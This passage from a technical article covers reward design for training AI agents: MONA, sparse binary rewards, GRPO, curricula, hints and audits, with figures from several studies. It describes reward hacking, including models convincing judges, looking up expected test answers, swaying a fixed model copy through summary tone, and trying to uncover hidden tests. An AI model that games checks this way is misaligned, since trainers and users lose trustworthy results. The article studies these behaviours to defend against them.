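These are small, artificial settings, and the researchers built each one to contain a multi-step hack. In the programming experiment they even told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. The results show that the mechanism works, but not how much ability MONA would lose on a realistic task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy when approval is perfect, and does at least as well as an expert when approval is based on how well that expert could expect to do. They also expect it to miss good strategies that no overseer would approve in advance, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake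 to top Go players. In January 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

### Judgements of steps are proxies too

Rating an agent's steps instead of checking its result still rewards a proxy, because the agent can learn to produce steps that look good, just as it can learn to produce results that pass. METR pointed out in 2025 that in any reinforcement learning that relies on a judge, the agent is optimizing to convince the judge. The models that Agrawal and colleagues trained on ungated step ratings learned to produce steps that looked good to the judge.

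Farquhar and colleagues show formally that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, such as by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well. MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, for example, the model could still have written a program that looked up the expected answers to its tests.

Some rater mistakes do much more harm than others. The model that rated the tests ignored coverage, and MONA still worked because trivial tests got no higher rating than thorough ones. An omission like this does little harm if the agent can't benefit from it later. A rater that gives higher marks to persuasive nonsense does more damage, because the agent benefits immediately and MONA will reinforce the nonsense.

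The approval also has to stay independent of outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task from the rewritten application. The model began hinting again, and learned to influence the fixed copy through the tone of its summaries. An overseer who wants more accurate approval will be tempted to look at results, but doing so brings back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

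In practice, whether to reward steps or results depends on which the trainer can judge more reliably. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step as large as the overseer can still evaluate accurately. In a proof, a step may be a line or two of reasoning. With unfamiliar software, the trainer may learn more from running it than from reading any single edit.

### Making the check harder to pass falsely

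A trainer who keeps the terminal reward can work on reducing φ.

**Hidden tests.** Keeping the tests and scoring code out of the agent's reach removes the easiest exploits, and METR's figures for o3 suggest that this helps. But it isn't complete protection, since METR also caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to uncover hidden tests. The tests should therefore run after the agent has finished, somewhere it can't access. They also have to vary, because if every test expects the answer "true", a program that always returns "true" will pass even if the agent never saw the tests.

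Checks on the state of the world can still be incomplete. In the booking example, checking only that the new record is in the clinic's database would also pass an agent that deleted another patient's booking to make room. Comparing the whole database before and after the attempt would catch this.

**Several independent checks.** The agent in the earlier example has a 1 percent chance of each kind of pass. If a second check accepts 95 percent of honest successes and 10 percent of false passes, honest successes that earn reward fall to 0.95 percent of attempts and false passes to 0.1 percent. The false share of the reinforcement drops from a half to about a tenth. These figures hold only at the start, since training will favour whatever gets through both checks. The second check also has to fail in different ways from the first. Two test suites on the same machine may share a weakness, and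 so may two judges built from the same language model. Each further check also rejects some honest work, which is a serious problem when honest successes are already rare.

A trainer can look for false passes by reading a random sample of the attempts that passed. When success is rare, there are few to read. A pass rate of 2 percent leaves only 20 passes in every 1,000 attempts. If a tenth of the passes are false, a random sample of 22 has a 90 percent chance of including at least one. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the false passes, the sample has to be about twice as large for the same chance of finding one. With a graded score, the trainer can start with suspiciously high results, as METR did on one set of tasks, but a binary reward gives no such clue. For tasks without that clue, METR used a language model to flag suspicious runs and then reviewed them by hand. When METR compared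 the two methods on the same runs, checking high scores and flagging with a model each missed cheating that the other found.

Audits can also reveal tasks that are impossible or have broken tests. A task that only ever produces false passes should be removed from the training set.

When an audit finds a false pass, METR recommends fixing the check instead of penalizing the agent for getting caught. Suppose an auditor catches 90 percent of clumsy exploits and 10 percent of subtle ones, and the trainer cuts the reward for those attempts from 1 to 0. A clumsy exploit that passes the check then earns 0.1 on average and a subtle one 0.9, so training favours the subtle one. Closing the loophole removes the reward for both if they depend on the same flaw. Somebody still has to notice the flaw, and METR warns that if the obvious cheating stops, trainers should look harder before concluding that the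 agent has become honest.

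## Why learning slows when only success pays

When success is rare, rewarding only success slows learning in three ways. The agent needs many attempts before it succeeds once. Most groups of attempts contain only failures, so the algorithm has no differences in reward to learn from. And when an attempt does succeed, the reward doesn't show which steps led to the success.

### Waiting for the first success

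If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. Long tasks make p small even for a competent agent. Suppose a task has fifty steps, the agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The agent then succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or about once in 194 attempts. At 95 percent per step it would succeed about once in 13 attempts, and at 80 percent about once in 70,000. An agent that can notice and correct its mistakes succeeds more often.

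Learning from success alone is slowest when the task works like a combination lock. A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, and each failed try rules out only one. A thief who never repeats a combination has an even chance of opening the lock within 5,000 tries, and every extra dial multiplies that number by ten. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that, with A possible actions at each of T steps, every learning algorithm has some task on which it needs about Aᵀ/2 attempts for an even chance of finding the best policy.

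Most tasks are much easier than a lock. Laidlaw and colleagues computed every possible state of 155 shortened video games and grid puzzles, then trained agents on them. One task was the first 50 moves of the Atari game Freeway. With three actions available at each move, learning it could take about 10²⁵ moves in the worst case. PPO solved it in under 1.5 million moves, and so did DQN, a method that learns to predict the return of each action.

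The reason is that a good move often improves the average result even if the agent plays randomly afterwards. In about two-thirds of the 155 environments, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest average return under random play. Laidlaw and colleagues build a simple algorithm on this. It tries every sequence of the next k actions, finishes each attempt at random, and averages the returns of m attempts per sequence. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. Over T steps this takes

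T² × Aᵏ × m = T² × Aᴴ moves, where H = k + log m / log A

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H that gives an even chance of finding the best policy. For the Freeway example, it is at most 10.2, well below the game's 50 moves.

On the bicycle lock, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. If the thief sets the first dial correctly and spins the other three at random, the lock opens once in 1,000 tries on average. If the first digit is wrong, it never opens. The thief needs about 700 tries with the correct digit for an even chance of opening the lock at least once. Since the thief doesn't know which digit is correct, testing all ten this way takes about 7,000 tries for the first dial alone.

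Now suppose the lock displays the number of correct dials after each try. If the other dials are spun at random, the count averages 1.3 when the first digit is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. Ten tries per digit are usually enough to tell the right digit from a wrong one. The feedback still comes only at the end of each try, but it is now graded. Similarly, Laidlaw and colleagues find that moving all of a task's step rewards to the end of the attempt leaves their bound on the effective horizon unchanged. A graded terminal reward can therefore avoid much of the search that a binary one requires.

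The effective horizon predicted how much training PPO needed far better than the worst-case bound did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 against 0.24. It predicted the benefit of progress rewards less well. Across 77 versions of the grid puzzles with these rewards added, the predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The theory covers only deterministic tasks and does not account for agents applying what they learned in one state to similar ones.

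Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, add progress rewards to a method that steers the agent towards unfamiliar states. They prove that certain progress rewards reduce how much experience the agent needs, and in their experiments the agent's eventual performance did not suffer.

### Groups with nothing to compare

A low success rate also shrinks the average update. Under a finish-only reward, failed attempts add nothing to the basic policy-gradient update, so on average

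update = p × (average of ∇ log π over successful attempts)

where ∇ log π is summed over all the actions in an attempt. If successes are equally informative at every stage of training, an agent that succeeds 1 percent of the time gets one-fiftieth of the push it would get at 50 percent. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change this average.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly makes up for this. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of 3.87 instead of 0.94. But rescaling can't help when every attempt in the group has the same reward. For a group of G attempts with a binary reward, the probability of this is

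(1 − p)ᴳ + pᴳ

The first term is the chance that all the attempts fail, and the second is the chance that they all succeed. The table gives the percentage of groups that provide no signal.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 98 | 94 |
| 0.5% | 96 | 92 | 73 |
| 1% | 92 | 85 | 53 |
| 5% | 66 | 44 | 4 |
| 20% | 17 | 3 | under 1 |
| 50% | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
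| 90% | 43 | 19 | under 1 |
| 99% | 92 | 85 | 53 |

An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time gets as little signal as one that succeeds 1 percent of the time, but this matters less for the more successful agent because it has little left to learn. The agent with the fifty-step task gets no signal from 96 percent of its groups of eight, even though it still has almost everything to learn.

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but at a success rate of 1 percent the agent still averages one success per hundred attempts. The trainer needs about 104 attempts for each useful group of 8 and about 135 for each useful group of 64, because the larger groups sometimes contain several successes.

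An average success rate can also understate the problem. If every task in a training set has a 5 percent success rate, 44 percent of groups of 16 attempts give no signal. If the agent solves one task in ten half the time and never solves the others, its average is still 5 percent, but 90 percent of its groups give no signal. It will probably get better at the tasks it can already do, and it will improve on the rest only if what it learns from those tasks carries over.

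### Why gated rewards arrive late

One might hope that auxiliary rewards would fill the gap, but a hard gate cancels them whenever every attempt in a group fails.

In a group with exactly one success, the bonus only makes the update larger, and GRPO's rescaling removes that increase. The table shows how often each case occurs in groups of eight.

| Success rate | No success: bonus has no effect (%) | One success: bonus affects only the size of the update (%) | Two or more: bonus can rank the successes (%) |
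|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 66.3 | 27.9 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 16.8 | 33.6 | 49.7 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 3.1 | 96.5 |
| 90% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

At a 90 percent success rate, the bonus adds a signal even to the 43 percent of groups in which every attempt succeeds, but at 1 percent it can rank successes in only about one group in 370. The gate blocks the auxiliary rewards during the *cold start*, the phase of training when the agent almost never succeeds and guidance would help it most.

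Rewarding only success stops the agent from collecting reward by going in circles, but it also means the algorithm can't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. A booking agent that fills in every field correctly but stops at the review page gets the same reward of 0 as one that never opens the form.

### Which steps deserved the reward

When the agent fails its fifty-step task, it has on average got about 45 steps right and 5 wrong, but GRPO gives all fifty the same negative advantage. Over many attempts, the penalties on right steps are offset because those steps sometimes appear in successes, while wrong ones never do. How fast the agent learns depends on how many attempts this takes.

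A simpler example shows how the noise grows with length. Each right step is worth one point, the agent gets each step right half the time, and the trainer gives the total as a reward at the end. To find out whether one particular step matters, the algorithm compares attempts in which the agent got it right with attempts in which it got it wrong. The difference averages one point however long the task is. The other T − 1 steps add random variation with a standard deviation of √((T − 1)/4). For the difference to be twice its standard error, the algorithm needs about

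4 × (T − 1) attempts

That is 36 attempts for a ten-step task and 396 for a hundred-step one. If the trainer rewarded each step separately, one right and one wrong example of each would be enough. The same attempts can be used for every step, so the number needed grows in proportion to the length of the task, much more slowly than the exponential growth for the lock. With a binary reward, the variation can't keep growing with task length, but each step usually has less influence on the result as tasks get longer, so the comparison still becomes harder.

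### When the total is enough

There are also proofs that final totals can carry nearly as much information as step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed set of finished attempts for which the trainer knows only the total reward. They fit a model that assigns a reward to every step, choosing it so that the assigned rewards add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use the assigned ones. When the trainer uses this model to estimate a policy's average reward, the error is at most a constant times

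T^(3/2) × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of attempts, N is the number of candidate reward models, one of which must be correct, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C, which measures *coverage*, is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any state more often than the policy that produced the data. Keeping the same accuracy on a task twice as long requires up to eight times as many attempts, so the number required grows quickly with task length, but not exponentially.

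If attempts reach a state by several routes and leave it by several others, the data combine early and late steps in many ways. This helps reveal when the model has overrated an early step and underrated a later one by the same amount, because errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

The size of C depends on what the state contains. Suppose the data come from an agent that made fifty random choices between two options, and the new policy always takes the first option. The new policy produces its sequence of fifty choices 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as often as the old one did. But if the state records only which step the agent has reached, the new policy takes the first option at each step only twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. Earlier analyses depended on the ratio for whole sequences, but Jia and colleagues show that the ratio for single choices is enough.

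The advantage largely disappears for a language model that chooses one token at a time. Its state is the whole text so far, so once two responses differ, they never share a state again. C then rises back to the ratio for whole sequences. Jia and colleagues point this out when they apply their result to DPO, which trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

C is also large if the data contain hardly any successes. Someone who spins the lock's four dials at random gets all four digits right once in 10,000 tries on average, so C is 10,000. The theorem shows that working out which steps mattered needn't be exponentially hard, provided the data cover the right steps well.

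Jia and colleagues conclude that if step rewards do work better in practice, the likely reason is a weakness in the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the total rewards. Basic GRPO has such a weakness because it doesn't estimate what each step contributed.

### When the agent has to explore

An agent that gathers its own data also has to decide what to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this that uses only the total reward of each attempt. It looks for step rewards and predicted returns that fit the totals so far, favours the combination with the highest predicted return, and acts on it. If the actual return is lower than predicted, the new data rule that combination out.

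The bound on the number of attempts needed grows with the cube of the task's length and with its *coverability*, which measures how hard it is for a single distribution of data to cover everything the candidate policies might do. The bound for a comparable algorithm with step rewards is smaller only by a factor of about the task's length. Coverability is low when different policies keep passing through the same states, but it can be exponentially high when every sequence of actions leads to its own state, as with text. The general algorithm also takes a lot of computation, and PPO and GRPO don't explore as systematically.

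Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from total rewards can take exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards, even when a task has only two steps and the agent knows exactly what its actions will do. In their example, the rewards depend on d hidden numbers, and the number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards but exponentially in d with totals alone. They show that learning from totals is as hard as a known problem in which the reward is flat unless the agent's choice points close to a hidden direction, which almost no choice does when there are many dimensions.

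This doesn't contradict the favourable results, which assume that data can cover the relevant actions. The two-step example has far too many actions for that. Its step rewards follow a simple pattern, so an agent that sees them can predict the rewards of actions it has never tried, but adding the two rewards together hides the pattern. Whether a terminal reward will work therefore depends less on the length of the task than on whether the agent can reach good actions often enough or predict them.

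These theorems have a further limit for finish-only rewards. They compare data on total rewards with data on the true step rewards that add up to those totals. If a task has value only when it succeeds, the true reward for every step before the last is zero, so the two kinds of data are identical. A progress reward helps on such a task because it adds the designer's knowledge of which steps tend to lead to success.

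### Three comparisons

In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a binary reward on an easy task and a hard one. They trained a five-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution. In Maze, the video has to show a path to the exit. In FlowFree, it has to join pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing. After the model had learned from videos of correct solutions, they trained it with a version of GRPO in groups of 16, using either a binary reward for a correct solution or a graded reward.

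| Puzzle | Solved before reinforcement learning (%) | Solved with binary reward, 1,000 steps (%) | Solved with graded reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1 | 72.9 | 72.2 |
| FlowFree | 2.4 | 2.5 | 7.9 |

On Maze, the binary reward did as well as the graded one. On FlowFree, it raised the share of test puzzles solved only from 2.4 to 2.5 percent, which is one more puzzle out of 1,000. The graded reward for FlowFree gave partial credit for leaving the dots in place, joining them, keeping each colour connected and filling the grid. The model received both rewards after it had finished the video, so the difference is in the grading rather than the timing.

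Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of successes within groups, but this seems to be only part of the explanation. By the formula above, if every FlowFree puzzle had a 2.4 percent chance of success, 68 percent of groups would contain no success, but the other 32 percent would still provide a signal. Perhaps most of the successes came from a few easy puzzles, so that far fewer groups were useful and what the model learned from them didn't carry over to harder puzzles.

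The partial credit created a risk of reward hacking. When the researchers removed a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, training could produce implausible-looking videos that satisfied parts of the check.

The effect of a binary reward can also differ between models on the same task. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed between two and eight paragraphs from long documents and trained language models to put them back in order. One reward was given only for a perfect order. The other also gave partial credit for the share of paragraphs in the right place, provided that the answer used each paragraph exactly once. With two paragraphs, the rewards are the same, because a valid answer gets both right or both wrong. With eight, a random order has a 1 in 40,320 chance of being perfect but puts one paragraph in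 the right place on average.

The researchers then tested the models on a separate benchmark of long-document tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored about the same with either reward, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M scored much worse with the binary one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that training became unstable because positive rewards were scarce, although they don't test this. That is plausible, because a group with no success doesn't change the model, while a single lucky guess in a group of eight would strongly reinforce whatever reasoning came before it.

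In a third experiment, an agent given a terminal reward learned more slowly than one also rewarded for progress, but performed equally well by the end of training. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to rotate a crystal, guided by its X-ray diffraction pattern, until one of its main axes lined up with the beam. The agent got 100 points for coming within five degrees of the target. In one version it also gained reward for each move closer and lost reward for each move away. In the other it lost one point per move, whatever the direction.

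This task is easier to solve by chance than FlowFree. The comparison used a cubic crystal, whose three equivalent axes can each point either way along the beam. In about 1 percent of all orientations, one of these axes is within five degrees of the beam, and the agent has 50 moves to find such an orientation. Even random turning should therefore succeed fairly often. Unlike GRPO, the learning algorithm stores past moves and learns from them repeatedly, so it can reuse a rare success many times. It also trains a second network to estimate the value of each move, so it doesn't have to give every move in a successful attempt the same credit.

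## Training methods that keep the terminal reward learnable

A trainer who wants to reward only success must make sure that some attempts succeed. The trainer can start with a more capable agent, set easier tasks, put the agent closer to the goal, help it during the attempt, or temporarily reward partial results. Most of these methods add no new reward for the agent to exploit, but they all reinforce any behaviour that passes the success check, even when the task hasn't been completed.

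### Imitating successful attempts

Language-model agents usually learn from demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents this way on TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions and then writes an itinerary. The itinerary succeeds only if it meets every constraint, such as the user's budget and each hotel's minimum stay. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking attempt 5,000 synthetic requests, kept the 1,198 attempts that succeeded in the right format, and trained much smaller Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to reproduce them.

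| Model size (parameters) | Success before imitation (%) | Success after imitation (%) | Groups of eight with no success after imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.0 | 6.9 | 56 |
| 3 billion | 0.0 | 12.2 | 35 |
| 7 billion | 0.1 | 19.7 | 17 |

The last column assumes that every request is equally hard, so the real figures are probably higher. Even so, imitation took the models from almost no signal to a usable one. The largest student nearly matched its teacher, which succeeded on 21.1 percent of a separate set of requests. Reinforcement learning then raised that student's success rate to as much as 62.8 percent.

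Imitation requires a person or system that can already do the task at least occasionally. Too much imitation can make the agent's attempts so similar that it stops discovering alternatives, so Wu and colleagues kept the imitation stage small. Imitation also doesn't always work. Sun and colleagues' programming agent imitated about 3,000 attempts and still fixed only one bug in 500.

Filtering demonstrations with the success check also keeps any in which the teacher passed the check without completing the task. A student that imitates these starts reinforcement learning already able to use the exploit, so the trainer should audit the demonstrations first.

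### Easier tasks and starts near the goal

A *curriculum* gives the agent easy tasks before hard ones. The booking agent could start with a one-field form and move on to a four-field form. The success check can stay the same throughout, but this method needs tasks of known difficulty.

A fixed order may be unnecessary if the training set contains enough easy tasks. Wu and colleagues trained their three-billion-parameter model on 1,000 requests, either of a single difficulty or in a mixture of 40 percent easy, 30 percent medium and 30 percent hard. The success rate on the full test set was 45.3 percent after training on easy requests, 41.1 percent on medium, 25.9 percent on hard and 49.9 percent on the mixture. A mixture can act as a curriculum by itself because hard tasks contribute nothing while every attempt at them fails, but begin to contribute once the agent has learned enough from the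 easier ones.

The trainer can also keep the same task but start the agent closer to the end. In the fifty-step task from the previous section, an agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time succeeds in 0.5 percent of its attempts. If it starts with only ten steps left, it succeeds in 35 percent. Once the agent has mastered those ten steps, the trainer can start it earlier in the task.

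Florensa and colleagues automated the choice of starting points for simulated robots in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method begins at a finished state, such as a key already in its lock, and takes short random walks away from it to find new starting points. It trains from those where the agent succeeds between 10 and 90 percent of the time, then takes further random walks from them. The trainer needs one example of a finished state and a simulator that can place the agent anywhere. The method also assumes that random moves can lead away from the goal and back, an assumption that fails if a step can't be undone.

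With a language model, the trainer can replay the first part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) points out that this doesn't solve the credit problem, because it is still hard to tell which early actions mattered. Starting near the goal adds no loops to exploit, but it makes any flaw in the final steps easier to find. If the booking site accepts an empty form, an agent that starts at the review page will discover this sooner.

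### Relabelling failures

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) stores a failed attempt a second time with its final state recorded as the goal, so the second copy counts as a success.

The paper illustrates this with a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time and has to turn a random starting row into a random target. It loses a point for every step that doesn't produce the target. Suppose the row starts as 0000, the target is 1011, and the agent flips the second, fourth, second and third bits:

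0000 → 0100 → 0101 → 0001 → 0011

The agent loses a point on each of the four steps and learns nothing about reaching 1011. If the trainer changes the target to 0011, the last step, which flips the third bit of 0001 to produce 0011, becomes a success. The agent receives the target as part of its input, so over many such examples it can learn to flip the bits that differ from the target, whatever the target is.

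Random search can't solve the task when there are many bits, because 40 bits have about 10¹² possible arrangements. DQN learned the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with relabelling.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects to target positions. With relabelling and a binary reward, the arm learned all three tasks. With several progress rewards based on the object's distance from the target, it failed every task, with or without relabelling. They suggested that reducing the distance at each step isn't the same as ending close enough to succeed. They also suggested that a penalty for moving the object the wrong way can teach an arm that can't move it precisely not to touch it. The result covers only simple distance rewards and one learning algorithm, so it doesn't show that progress rewards generally fail.

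Relabelling suits tasks where any outcome could have been somebody's goal. For example, a form submitted with the wrong date is a correct booking for that date. Relabelling doesn't help with an invalid proof, which doesn't prove some other theorem. Relabelling also fits GRPO poorly, because GRPO compares fresh attempts at the same prompt, whereas DQN can learn from stored moves whatever the agent was trying to do at the time. Relabelling can also reward the agent for luck. If the clinic's website assigned the date at random, the agent would be rewarded as though it had chosen that date.

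### Returning to promising states

Agents that explore by slightly varying their actions often fail to return to a good position they have already reached. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet and colleagues, 2019) keeps an archive of the situations an agent has reached and the moves that led to each. It picks a situation, restores the simulator to that point, explores randomly from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. A second stage trains a policy to reproduce the best attempts reliably when the game includes randomness.

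Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must cross rooms full of hazards before scoring. This was nearly four times the previous best. The method needs a simulator that can save and restore its state, and a rule for deciding when two situations count as the same. Its archive of visited states adds no reward, but it preserves paths to bugs as well as paths to real successes.

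ARPO, a current method for language models, uses a related idea. It starts new branches partway through an attempt, at points where the model is unsure what to write next. Wu and colleagues found that it raised their smallest model's success rate from 30.1 to 37.5 percent. Their largest model did worse with ARPO than with plain GRPO, at 58.3 against 62.8 percent, and training took 547 GPU-hours instead of 368.

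### An opponent that keeps pace

AlphaZero, which DeepMind researchers described in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go from a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. With this reward, a beginner playing a champion would lose every game and get −1 each time, so it couldn't tell its better moves from its worse ones. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, as Tesauro's backgammon program had, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was.

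Training AlphaZero to play chess took about 44 million games, even though a look-ahead search supplemented the terminal reward. AlphaZero learned to predict the winner from any position, used those predictions to search for better moves, and trained its policy to choose the moves the search selected.

Most tasks have no opponent, but an agent can sometimes set its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model invents programming problems and then tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. The model gets no reward for inventing a problem that it always or never solves, which keeps the difficulty close to its ability. But the model can also exploit the reward for inventing problems, by inventing obscure ones that teach little. AlphaZero could not exploit its reward this way, because the rules of the game set the problem and decided the winner.

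### Hints and teachers that fade out

A hint makes success more likely without changing the reward. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (Fu, 2026) tested this with a two-billion-parameter model on 20,830 mathematics problems that include pictures, selected because the model almost never solved them. At the start of training, 85 to 97 percent of groups of four attempts contained no correct answer. Giving the model the first half of a reference solution raised its success rate from 7.2 to 34.4 percent.

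In the main experiment, the share of attempts with a hint fell from 95 to 5 percent over the first 300 steps, and the last 200 steps had no hints. The final model solved 51.4 percent of similar held-out problems, compared with 41.0 percent for the model trained with plain GRPO. On a separate benchmark, it solved 31.2 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for the plain GRPO model. Hints gave no such benefit in an earlier experiment, where the share of groups that failed started at 77 percent and soon fell to about 30 percent.

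Each method had only one training run. Earlier runs of the same GRPO set-up varied with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The 10.4-point gain is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. Plain GRPO still reached 41 percent despite the many empty groups. With 256 problems per step, even if only 3 percent of groups are non-empty, about eight remain to learn from.

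Hints require reference solutions, and a model that sees most of a solution can learn to copy its ending. Fu checked for exploits and found that guessing could account for at most 8.7 percent accuracy. Problems that closely resembled ones in the training set inflated the scores by about three points.

A teacher can also help throughout an attempt. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answer, and a larger teacher model scores each token by how likely it would have been to write that token itself. Fu compared several ways of using a teacher.

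| Training | Held-out problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Success reward only | 41.0 |
| Teacher's scores only | 40.5 |
| Success reward, plus teacher's scores on failed attempts throughout | 40.8 |
| Success reward, plus teacher's scores that fade to zero | 49.6 |
| Success reward, plus fading scores and hints | 49.4 |

The two combined methods in the middle of the table differ both in whether the teacher's influence fades and in which attempts the teacher scores, so fading may not explain the whole gap. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) argues for withdrawing the teacher because a student that always has to imitate it can't surpass it. Fu makes the same argument about the teacher-only run, although the teacher solved only 27.9 percent of the training problems and its student solved 40.5 percent of the held-out ones. Either the two figures were scored differently, or a student can sometimes surpass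 the teacher it imitates.

### Dropping groups that teach nothing

DAPO, a variant of GRPO published in 2025, uses dynamic sampling. It discards groups in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, since these give no signal, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Every update then uses a full batch, but the agent still has to make the discarded attempts, and the batch never fills if the agent never succeeds. At a success rate of 1 percent with groups of 16 attempts, filling a batch of 32 useful groups takes about 215 groups, or 3,450 attempts.

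With gated rewards, dynamic sampling also discards the auxiliary signal from groups in which every attempt succeeds. This may help if the concern is that the agent will trade success for auxiliary reward. Dynamic sampling doesn't protect against false passes, since a group of attempts at an impossible task looks useful if one of them falsely passes.

Wu and colleagues compared DAPO with plain GRPO at three model sizes. The smallest model scored higher with DAPO (36.9 percent, against 30.1 with GRPO), but the middle one scored lower (45.6 against 48.2), as did the largest (58.4 against 62.8). The researchers take these results, together with those for ARPO, as evidence that only weaker models need elaborate exploration. However, their version of DAPO didn't replace the discarded groups. Those groups had no effect on the direction of an update, so dropping them could only change its size. Some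 of the differences may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

### From a dense reward to a terminal one

A trainer can begin with partial credit and withdraw it once the agent starts to succeed. The study by Wu and colleagues is the fullest test of this so far. They scored each itinerary on eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and on the user's own constraints. From these scores they built four rewards:

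- **SUM** adds the share of commonsense rules met, the share of user constraints met, a point for meeting all of the first kind, a point for meeting all of the second, and a point for success.
- **MACRO** leaves out the two shares and keeps the three points.
- **SUCCESS** gives one point for an itinerary that meets everything.
- **CURRICULUM** uses SUM for the first two passes through the training data, MACRO for the next two and SUCCESS for the last.

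The agent receives all of these rewards at the end of the attempt, so the "dense" reward is a graded terminal reward.

| Itinerary | SUM | MACRO | SUCCESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets 4 of 8 rules and neither constraint | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Meets 7 of 8 rules and both constraints | 2.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Meets everything | 5 | 3 | 1 |

After the imitation stage, each model trained on 1,000 new travel requests in groups of eight. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 other travel requests and on seven sets of factual questions, which the models answered by searching Wikipedia. The first number in each cell is the percentage of travel requests that succeeded, and the second is the average accuracy on the factual questions.

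| Model size | After imitation | SUM | MACRO | SUCCESS | CURRICULUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9 / 11.5 | 33.1 / 24.3 | 30.1 / 25.6 | 33.8 / 21.8 | 34.9 / 16.9 |
| 3 billion | 12.2 / 30.7 | 47.0 / 31.6 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 46.6 / 31.6 | 49.9 / 35.0 |
| 7 billion | 19.7 / 41.9 | 62.8 / 36.7 | 58.9 / 42.9 | 60.9 / 38.7 | 57.0 / 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the best reward depends on model size, with the schedule working best for the two smaller models and SUM for the largest. They also call success-only rewards suboptimal because SUCCESS never came first. But it came second at two sizes and trailed the best reward by only 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points across the three sizes. With 1,000 test requests, a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 3 points, even before counting variation between training runs, and they report no error bars. A safer reading is that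 the choice among these four rewards made little difference to the models' travel planning once imitation had given them some successes.

They also conclude that an overly dense reward makes a model worse at other tasks. The largest model's accuracy on factual questions fell from 41.9 to 36.7 percent with SUM. But it also fell to 38.7 percent with SUCCESS, the least dense reward, so density can't fully explain the drop.

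The study's other findings concern the training conditions:

- Larger models did better with every reward.
- Increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 requests raised the middle model's success from 37.5 to 49.9 percent. Another 1,000 raised it only to 50.8 percent and lowered accuracy on the factual questions from 35.0 to 32.2 percent.
- Random tool failures did little harm up to a rate of 5 percent, but success fell clearly at 10 percent.

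### What the schedule can and can't replace

In an earlier study, *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of schedule and got very different results with a success-only reward. They trained Qwen3 models on 180 TravelPlanner requests, apparently without an imitation stage. Their rewards correspond to the four above, except that an itinerary in the wrong format earned nothing. The table gives average success over five runs of 500 steps.

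| Reward | 8 billion parameters (%) | 32 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Like SUM | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| Like MACRO | 13.3 | 44.1 |
| Success only | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| Schedule | 27.1 | 47.0 |

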